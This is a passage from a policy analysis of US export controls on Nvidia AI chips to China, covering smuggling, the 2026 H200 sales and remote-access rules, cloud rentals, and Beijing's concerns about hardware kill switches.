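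IFP also argues that the 250,000 H200s made for China up to early 2026 probably took capacity from chips for American customers, because factories that make advanced chips and their memory have more orders than they can fill. The argument is weaker for chips that already exist. American demand for the H200 and related chips has fallen since early 2025, and IFP finds only weak public evidence that selling old stock to China would leave American buyers short.

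### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Critics of denying chips to a rival state object that the chips get through anyway. Nvidia previously said it had found no evidence of this, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He blamed a supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers to data centres and cloud companies, and each sale makes the chips harder to track.

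Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. *'Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that senators questioned Huang about a detained Megaspeed executive and alleged attempts to send restricted chips to China. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang as saying the inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". But he also said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. His admission about smuggling in general therefore does not settle what happened to Megaspeed's chips.

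Investigators also want to know what Nvidia knew, because an exporter's liability often depends on it. Huang says the company did not know of any diversion when it sold the chips. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

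Even if Megaspeed diverted nothing, the case supports part of the argument for denying chips to China. Singapore is friendly to the United States and Megaspeed let Nvidia's inspectors in, but they still could not see everything they wanted to. Ending sales did not bring back the chips Megaspeed already had. An American inspector in Shanghai could expect less cooperation. But refusing to sell to China also gives Chinese buyers a reason to pay a middleman in Singapore.

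Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved into China. A 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. CSIS left smuggled chips out of its count of Chinese compute because they were too hard to quantify. Criminal cases give only a minimum. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) links to a report of an American arrest over an alleged $300 million scheme to smuggle GPU servers. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be 10,000 chips at most.

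Prices give some indication of whether smugglers can meet demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (almost 900,000 dollars) for a server with eight H200s, according to one person who spoke to Reuters for the AsiaOne report. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia was reportedly asking licensed Chinese buyers for 27,000 dollars per chip, which would come to 216,000 dollars for the eight chips without the rest of the server. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain under the stricter controls, cost more than 20 million yuan.

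If chips were easy to smuggle past the ban, sellers would undercut one another and prices would not be so high. The price increase could partly reflect growing Chinese demand for AI, and a single anonymous source is thin evidence. Still, it suggests that smugglers bring in enough chips for a determined buyer but far too few for an industry.

### Leaks through the rules themselves

Some of the largest leaks involved chip components rather than smuggled finished chips. IFP reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used shell companies to buy over two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, from TSMC. Huawei also bought a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory after plans to restrict it leaked nearly six months before the restrictions began. IFP estimated in 2025 that these stocks might be enough for about a million of Huawei's Ascend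 910C chips. The H200 is about 30 per cent more powerful than the 910C, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so a million 910Cs would equal about 770,000 H200s, almost the whole cap under the 2026 rule.

Nvidia also sold China chips that it had designed to fall just under the legal limits. The H800, a slightly modified version of the banned H100, was on sale for months before BIS restricted it, and DeepSeek used it. The H20 was slow at training but about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. In spring 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had orders for 1.3 million H20s, worth over 16 billion dollars.

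The same thing may be happening again. The AsiaOne report says that these three companies have ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. The cards' combined list price is more than 35 billion dollars. They are poor substitutes for H200s in a large training run but are better suited to inference.

IFP uses these cases to argue for better rules, and they support that conclusion as much as they support the case against denial. But they also show that denial requires officials to predict which chips and components will matter and to act before buyers can stockpile them, which American officials have often failed to do.

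### Chinese-made chips

Denial would lose most of its force if China could make enough good chips itself. Chinese manufacturers are behind mainly because they lack the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. One of them, SMIC, has partly got round this by using older machines to print a fine pattern in several passes. It reached the 7-nanometre generation of chips this way in 2022, which CSIS describes as well beyond what experts had thought possible. Memory chips are another bottleneck, because Huawei has depended on its stockpile of them.

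Estimates of China's AI chip output differ widely. The IAPS memo cites an IFP estimate that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 Nvidia Hopper chips a year, a generation that includes the H200. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, uses a deliberately high assumption that Huawei will make 2 million AI chips in 2026. If each matched Huawei's 910C, together they would equal about 1.5 million H200s.

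| Estimate of Chinese output | H200-equivalents a year | Time to make 890,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, low end | 227,400 | 3.9 years |
| IFP, high end | 606,400 | 1.5 years |
| CFR's high assumption for Huawei in 2026 | About 1.5 million | 7 months |

IAPS therefore uses a figure towards the middle of a wide range when it describes the cap as about two years of Chinese production. If China makes as many chips as in CFR's high case, the sales would advance it by months.

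These numbers are all small compared with American production. Even on its high assumptions, CFR puts Huawei's output at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's output doubles each year, because Nvidia is selling more chips and each new generation is faster. According to Stanford figures cited by the American Action Forum, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

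Comparing Huawei's chip output with Nvidia's is a good way to judge which country can train the biggest model, but not what China's army or police can do. Two million Huawei chips could run a great many surveillance systems, regardless of how many Nvidia sells elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much American sales affect Chinese chipmakers. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that H200s would add to China's supply and do little to slow its own industry. Beijing has limited imports in 2026 to keep customers for Chinese chips, which supports this argument. James concluded in August that the H200 had arrived too late because domestic chips already had the market. But they have it partly because of government policy, and the grey-market prices suggest that many Chinese companies would still rather have Nvidia's.

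### More efficient algorithms

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the case for denial rests on an outdated view of AI. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms rather than more hardware. DeepSeek released a highly competitive model for much less than its American rivals had spent, partly through better memory management and synthetic data (training material written by other models). Chatham House adds that countries also benefit from spreading small, cheap models through the economy, which does not require the best chips.

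DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against export controls than it looks. The company trained on American chips that were only somewhat worse than the best, so it does not show that a laboratory could manage without them. American laboratories can also adopt any method DeepSeek publishes and run it on more chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited the computing resources of Chinese companies.

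Efficiency does limit how long denial can hold back any particular ability. Suppose that one country has *k* times as much compute as another, and that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of *f* each year. If both use the same algorithms and neither adds chips, the country with less compute reaches that level later by

log *k* ÷ log *f* years.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a country with a tenth of another's compute reaches that ability about two years later. If it falls ninefold, the delay is about one year. In both cases, the leading country has advanced further by then. Denying chips to a rival can therefore preserve a lead for as long as the gap in compute lasts, but it can only postpone the rival's first use of a given ability.

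The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the H200 sales would shorten the delay. With a threefold fall each year, a 60 per cent increase in China's compute would shorten it by about five months, a doubling by seven or eight, and IAPS's figure of a 250 per cent increase by nearly fourteen. These estimates rest on the simplifying assumption that all of a country's chips could work on one model.

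### What a delay can achieve

The American Action Forum compares the current controls with those of the Cold War, when the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through a committee called CoCom. Those restrictions delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it, and the forum thinks AI controls should likewise aim only to delay.

CSIS thinks the effect of a delay depends on how large the leading models become. In 2025 it estimated that China could already gather enough American, Chinese and smuggled chips to build a cluster of 100,000, the size used for the largest American training runs at the time, and perhaps clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. Denying China chips could not prevent this because it needed to supply only one laboratory well, whatever the national totals. But if a leading model in 2030 needs millions of chips, a country that relies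 on smuggling and stockpiles will probably fall short. This prediction assumes that each new generation of models will need more chips than the last, and that Chinese factories will not catch up first.

The case for denying China advanced chips is stronger if the aim is to slow its largest AI projects than if the aim is to keep chips from its army. Smugglers can supply thousands of chips even when they cannot supply hundreds of thousands. The Chinese government also decides who gets scarce chips, and it could put the army ahead of shopping websites and start-ups. The shortage would then hurt the army mainly by slowing the civilian laboratories whose models it uses, and the harm would depend on how much the army needs the best of those models.

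## The case for selling chips within limits, or renting out access instead

A ban on advanced chips leaves Chinese companies to buy from smugglers or from Huawei. Nvidia and parts of the Trump administration think the United States should instead sell them older American chips under conditions. Another option is to keep the chips in data centres outside China and rent Chinese companies time on them. The operator could then cut off a customer's access, which a seller cannot do after handing over the chips.

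### Nvidia's case for selling

In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a public interview, Nvidia's chief executive at the time argued against conceding the Chinese market. He called it the world's second-largest technology market and said no other could replace it.

Much of Nvidia's hold on its customers comes from software. Programmers run calculations on its chips using its CUDA system, which comes with hundreds of ready-made software packages. A laboratory that moves to Huawei's chips has to replace those packages, rewrite some of its own code and tune everything again for speed. Huang said half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they stop using American technology, he argued, they will build a Chinese alternative, from chips to applications, and Chinese companies will export it as fast as they can.

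His precedent is 5G mobile networks. Huawei had about a billion phone users in China to itself, which let it grow before it sold its equipment across China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The comparison is weaker for AI chips, because Huawei cannot yet make enough of them for China. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe short-term shortage of AI chips to export.

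Huang also denied that Nvidia's absence had held China back. He said that the Chinese chip industry had doubled each year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 per cent. At those rates, an industry a twentieth the size of its rival would catch up in six or seven years. But Nvidia has grown much faster than 30 per cent a year, and its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. Huang's figures also do not show that the ban caused China's growth. The Chinese government was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, and Nvidia sold modified chips to China for much of the period he described.

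Another argument for selling is that Chinese sales help pay for American research. At present they are too small to matter much. Licensed sales in the quarter to October were 2.4 billion dollars, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia sold all of the 890,000 H200s that IAPS thinks the rule allows, at the reported price of 27,000 dollars, it would receive 24 billion dollars, less than three weeks of revenue at its current rate. Huang's argument makes more sense for an open Chinese market than for the limited one Washington has offered.

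The administration gives similar reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump promised that the sales would benefit American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

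Supporters of the sales also point out that the H200 is an old chip. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, does about 2.3 times as many operations a second, so American companies should stay ahead if they alone can buy the newest chips. But a Chinese laboratory could get about the same raw processing power from 23 H200s as from ten B200s, though it would have to connect more chips and use about 60 per cent more electricity. China could probably supply the extra electricity, since Huang himself said that it has twice as much energy as the United States. Limiting the number of chips therefore protects the American lead more than limiting their age does.

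### When dependence gives the seller leverage

Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA would help Nvidia's business. It would give Washington leverage over how they use the chips only if Chinese companies feared losing American supplies enough to refuse to serve China's army.

Suppose that a buyer gains *G* by breaking its promise. There is a probability *p* that the seller finds out, and a probability *q* that it then cuts off supplies, which would cost the buyer *L*. A buyer who considers nothing else will keep the promise only if

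*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*.

If the seller would detect one breach in ten and act on half of those, the threat of cutting off supplies would deter the buyer only if it stood to lose more than 20 times what it gained by cheating.

The size of that loss depends on the Chinese alternatives and, as IAPS pointed out, on how many chips the buyer is still waiting for. Carrying out the threat also weakens it, because a customer that has lost its supplier once has a strong reason to pay for a replacement.

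The buyer must also believe that Washington would act. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports while the Commerce Department stood in the way. A Chinese company following that dispute could reasonably expect any punishment to come slowly.

Even a company that badly wants American chips may not be free to refuse its government. If the army asks Alibaba for time on its H200s, the threat of cutting off supply works only if Chinese officials also care about losing it. They have shown less interest in the chips than Chinese companies have. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that by January 2026 Trump's adviser David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. Beijing has since let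 in only a small number.

Export controls have given the United States some bargaining power on other issues. Tan reports that Washington secured continued access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending its new controls on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. But China had gained its own leverage by restricting rare earths, and it makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons need. Cases of a Chinese company refusing the Chinese army for fear of losing chips are much harder to find, although such a refusal would probably stay secret.

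### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

Under the H200 rule of January 2026, the exporter must make a list of promises and provide supporting evidence before shipping any chips, so the rule does not rely on dependence alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews an application case by case only if the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out and falls below the ceilings on processing performance and memory bandwidth. An H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, below the ceiling of 6,500.

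Several conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Total exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in processing power, may not exceed 50 per cent of what American customers have received for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. Because both totals count the same product, this works as a cap on the number of chips. The cap is separate for each eligible product and rises as Americans buy more of it. It does not limit how many of the chips a single Chinese laboratory may have.

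The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Barred organisations may not use the chips remotely either. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers and secures its building, and the exporter passes this to BIS with a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

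Under one condition, a buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's permission to give the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and publishes many of its models, from publishing any model it trained on licensed H200s. The condition does not seem to cover a laboratory that keeps all its chips for itself. Such a laboratory could train a model on H200s and publish the weights, and the army could download them without anyone breaking this part of the licence.

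Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States, and it cannot have any financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. There is no such test for the conditions on who will use the chips.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. It therefore treats an application to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou more favourably than one to send them to Alibaba in Malaysia, where American officials would have a better chance of getting into the data centre. BIS can still approve exports to Chinese companies' data centres abroad, as it reportedly did for most of ByteDance's and Tencent's chips.

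The rule mentions no payment to the US government. Trump had said in December 2025 that the government would receive 25 per cent of H200 sales, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A tariff on imports can have a similar effect, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips covered by the same performance thresholds alongside the new policy. A 25 per cent charge on 2.4 billion dollars of sales would bring in 600 million dollars. That income gives the government a reason to keep approving sales, which makes a threat to stop them a little less believable.

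BIS does not list the H200 policy among the main changes in its later rule of November 2026. The trade has almost stopped anyway, because Beijing has held back imports and Nvidia is no longer shipping.

### Chinese companies' use of rented chips

For years Chinese companies could use American chips without buying any. BIS advised in January 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai that could not get a licence to buy a Blackwell chip could legally rent one in Indonesia or the United States.

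Tan lists the reported cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have tried to get restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

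The INF Tech and Tencent chips together have about as much raw processing power as 39,000 H200s, not far short of the 50,000 or so H200s that may have reached mainland China by November 2026. These cases come from press reports, which leave out an unknown number of other contracts, so the true total is probably much larger. But many individual customers may be small. Tan points out that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one.

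### What a cloud operator can see and do

A cloud operator keeps billing records for each account and can also measure electricity use and the traffic between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange data constantly. The load from inference usually rises and falls with the number of people using the model. An operator can therefore often tell training from inference without opening the customer's files. These measurements do not show whether the model will be used to translate documents or to choose military targets.

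How much more the operator can see depends on the service. If it hosts a finished model, it can read customers' questions because they pass through its own software. If a customer rents whole servers and installs its own programs, the operator sees much less. Recent Nvidia chips can also encrypt a customer's data during processing, so that the operator cannot read it. Tan writes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could. A contract could require monitoring, but a Chinese laboratory would then have to trust a foreign company with its trade secrets.

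An operator can refuse any customer it can identify. According to Tan, a renter can get round this by signing up through a shell company, hiding its location with a virtual private network, or dividing a training job between data centres so that its full size isn't visible at any one of them.

An operator can cut off a customer in minutes by cancelling the account's credentials and stopping its jobs, and can give the chips to somebody else the same day. The customer may not lose much work, because training software regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, which the customer can download during training. It loses the chips it needed to finish training but keeps the last copy it downloaded. Once a customer has downloaded a finished model, the operator cannot control it, and the customer can run it on Chinese chips.

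Rented chips suit some military tasks better than others. Tan says autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require physical access to chips, while training and intelligence analysis can run in the cloud. An army would also take a large risk by relying in wartime on a data centre that its enemy could close.

The United States has the most power over a rented chip when an American company runs it on American soil. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the government collect intelligence from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries for this reason. If so, American intelligence agencies may learn less about the customers that interest them most than about other customers.

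### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo to train advanced models on American chips.

The rule regulates the chips and leaves the legal position on cloud services mostly unchanged. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to an overseas data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies. If a data centre takes on these customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. BIS will review applications case by case.

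Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a total performance score above 12 million, counted across all the sites an operator has networked to work as one. That equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about seven times the limit. With 760 H200s, a laboratory would need about seven and a half months to train the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section, but it could run 380 copies of the finished model at once. The limit therefore restricts training much more than use. A customer could also stay below the limit by renting from several unrelated companies, although the slow links between them would make a single large training run difficult.

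BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, because it says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption matters a great deal to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. But it depends on the operator knowing what its customer is using the chips for, since the same chips could train a language model.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies do not need this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Department warns that governments could face import restrictions or tighter controls if they tolerate evasion.

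Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told genuine data-centre operators that its guidance on Chinese companies' foreign units did not require them to stop using the chips they had. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable". It is too early to know how many licences BIS will grant or how many operators will drop their Chinese customers.

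The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TechSpot, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy.

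The rule does not cover Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States, because supplying chips there is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would cover them by treating remote access as an export. Tan argues for dealing with rentals in both Asia and the United States, since Chinese companies that can no longer rent in Asia may try to rent in America.

### Leverage against access

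Tan's main argument against ending rentals is that the United States can do it only once. If it waits, it can still cut China's computing power quickly when Chinese AI becomes more threatening. If it ends rentals now, China may speed up its own chip production or restrict rare earths again, and data centres in Southeast Asia may switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. The United States would also lose whatever it learns from watching Chinese customers.

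Washington could act more than once under a licensing system, because BIS could approve short contracts, require operators to report unusual activity, and later refuse to renew a licence. But this would work only if Chinese companies expected BIS to approve some applications. If they expected it to refuse them all, they would stop applying and Washington would have no licences left to withdraw.

Ending rentals could also strengthen the American position on sales, because a Chinese company that can rent B200s in Japan has little reason to accept strict conditions on buying the slower H200. Tan makes this point on behalf of those who want cloud controls. It also complicates the case for dependence, since a customer with more ways to reach American chips loses less when Washington closes one of them.

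| | Company in China buys the chips | It rents from an Asian company | It rents in the United States from an American company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the work | The buyer or the Chinese state | The operator or its host government | The operator or the US government |
| What US officials can learn | What the buyer reports | What the operator or host government shares | Account records, and possibly more through surveillance |
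| What the customer keeps after a cut-off | The chips and its models | The models it has downloaded | The models it has downloaded |

The United States keeps more control over a given amount of computing power by renting it out than by selling it, and keeps the most by renting it out from its own territory. Its current rules only partly reflect this. BIS will consider H200 sales to sites in China, where it has the least control after delivery, but discourages large rentals in friendly countries, where it has more.

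Neither arrangement gives much control over small military jobs, which an army can hide behind another customer or run on Chinese chips. Renting gives leverage mainly over companies that need thousands of chips for months to train a leading model. If Washington expects that it will need to stop such training in a crisis, it has a reason to let some rentals continue under licence. The drawback is that Chinese companies will keep every model they finish and download before then.

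## China's case against chips that another state can control

If American officials could see where a chip was and switch it off, chip sales to China would be safer for the United States because officials could enforce a ban on military use. But the sales would be more dangerous for China, because officials could also switch off a Chinese bank's computers during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.

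No large state would willingly run its economy on machines that a rival could watch or disable, and China's security argument does not depend on the United States having abused that power. A data centre may use its chips for five years, longer than an American presidential term, so a buyer has to consider what the next government might do as well as what this one promises. In a war, a list of where China's AI chips were running would also help an enemy choose targets.

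Chinese officials also object to the breadth of the American rules, which since October 2022 have restricted advanced chips for all buyers in China, including civilian ones. On 17 November 2026, a day after Washington announced its rule on remote access, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo also complained of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern dealings between, say, a Chinese company and a Malaysian data centre.

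The commerce ministry had protested in similar terms in June (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts...*, 2026). In November it added that the new rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

American policy gives the Chinese reading some support. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes advanced compute as a source of "economic dynamism and novel military capabilities" and proposes denying it to foreign adversaries. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to limit China's economy as well as its military. The 2026 rules fit that conclusion less well. The H200 policy lets commercial companies buy the chips, and the remote access rule exempts the recommender systems that Chinese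 shopping and video companies depend on. The United States would be unlikely to exempt those systems if its main aim were to hold back Chinese business.

### The questioning of Nvidia over the H20

In mid-2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk that the chip contained "backdoors", or hidden ways around its security.

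Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It did not name the experts or give any test result, code or example of an H20 reporting its location or shutting down.

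The CAC's claim about American lawmakers was true. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which at that stage would have required location checks on controlled chips. A week before the summons, the AI Action Plan had directed officials to explore the same idea. The CAC therefore had good evidence that some Americans wanted such functions in chips, but it published no evidence that Nvidia had put them in the H20.

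State media went further than the regulator. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, alleged that Nvidia's chips could allow "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor. A commentary from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs". David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, notes that the commentary never ran in the printed paper, where the leadership signals its views. An editor posted it on the app WeChat, in a chatty style meant to get it shared. The commentary was not an official finding, and Bandurski reads it as an attempt to make Nvidia squirm.

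Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening and later published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers", who might learn to use it themselves. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia also distinguished hidden hardware controls from software that customers choose to run.

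Nvidia would have issued the same denial whether or not the charge against the H20 was true, though the discovery of a hidden switch would put its worldwide sales at risk. The charge is unproven on the public evidence. It is also nearly impossible to disprove, because even years of testing could miss a hidden function.

The summons was not a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about 70,000 dollars. The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the CAC reviewed the American memory-chip maker Micron and failed it in less than two months. Some operators of important infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

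### China's own limits on foreign chips

By August 2025 Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), the advice was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. The *Financial Times* reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money.

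American officials had made the H20 harder for China to accept by the way they defended its sale at home. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism grew after the treasury and commerce secretaries said publicly that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth. ThePrint's *China doesn't trust Nvidia chips*, an Indian opinion column, reports that Chinese analysts called the sales a trap to prolong China's dependence. They could reach this view from the public debate in Washington, where keeping Chinese developers dependent was one of the main arguments for the sales.

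China treated the more powerful H200 in much the same way until July 2026, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for limited numbers. Each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up its aim of self-sufficiency.

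ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the first deliveries in August, far too few to compete with the largest American clusters (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)). Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong cannot power them. The 600,000 reportedly in storage there by November would need about 840 megawatts. AsiaOne reports that small quantities of chips have moved through intermediaries and indirect routes, so some Chinese buyers appear to be evading their own government's limits as well as American ones.

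### A controllable chip or a slower one

Suppose that a Chinese company can buy a foreign chip that a rival government could disable, or a slower domestic chip at the same price. Both would last five years. At the start of each year there is a probability *h* that the foreign chip stops for good, and the domestic chip does a fraction *s* as much work. The company can expect the same total work from either chip when

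(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + (1 − *h*)³ + (1 − *h*)⁴ + (1 − *h*)⁵ = 5*s*.

The table gives the break-even risk for Huawei's 910C against two Nvidia chips, based on their raw processing power. If the risk is higher than this, the domestic chip is the better purchase.

| Foreign chip | Domestic alternative | Domestic chip's relative output | Break-even risk of shutdown per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 910C | 77% | 9% |
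| H200 | 910C that loses a third of its output to software problems | 51% | 21% |
| B200 | 910C | 33% | 34% |

These rough figures show how much foreign control a company might accept for greater speed. Few Chinese executives would put the chance of a shutdown as high as 9 per cent a year, so most companies would still choose the H200. The high grey-market prices for Nvidia's chips are consistent with this.

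Chinese companies accept even more foreign control when they rent chips in data centres abroad, since the operator can close their account in minutes. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China.

The Chinese government has more to lose than any one company. A shutdown would probably hit every foreign chip in the country at once, during a crisis, and would hurt people who had never bought a chip. If the risk of a shutdown were 2 per cent a year, the chance of one within five years would be nearly 10 per cent, but an H200 would still do about 22 per cent more work on average than a 910C over that period. The domestic 910C would be the better choice only if a shutdown caused extra damage worth about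 nine years of the H200's work. Losing a national payments system might do that much damage, unlike losing a video app's recommendations.

Beijing's rules roughly follow this reasoning. Its warnings were strongest for government and security work, and it prefers companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese chips for inference. If the chips stop working, a laboratory can resume training from a saved copy on other chips, but a hospital or bank that relies on a running model loses the service immediately. But reserving inference for Chinese chips also guarantees Huawei a large market. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Both motives lead to the same rule, so we cannot infer from the rule which matters more.

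### The bind for the seller

A shutdown function would make American threats against buyers much stronger. A company that let the Chinese army use its chips would risk losing the ones it already had, as well as future deliveries. But Beijing would probably keep out any chip known to have such a function. In 2025 it discouraged H20 purchases when tracking was still a proposal in Washington.

If the chips have no function that lets another state control them, Chinese officials have one less reason to refuse them, but Washington has to rely on the buyers' promises. The remaining reasons to sell are revenue, which is small at present, and Chinese dependence on Nvidia's software, which Beijing is trying to end.

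Washington has the least room to attach controls to older chips, which are the ones it is most willing to sell to China. On the table's figures, a company would accept almost four times as much risk to get a B200 as to get an H200, because the domestic alternative is much slower than the B200. But Washington refuses to sell the B200 to China. It offers the older H200, which Chinese buyers can more easily do without.

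### How each side's precautions alarm the other

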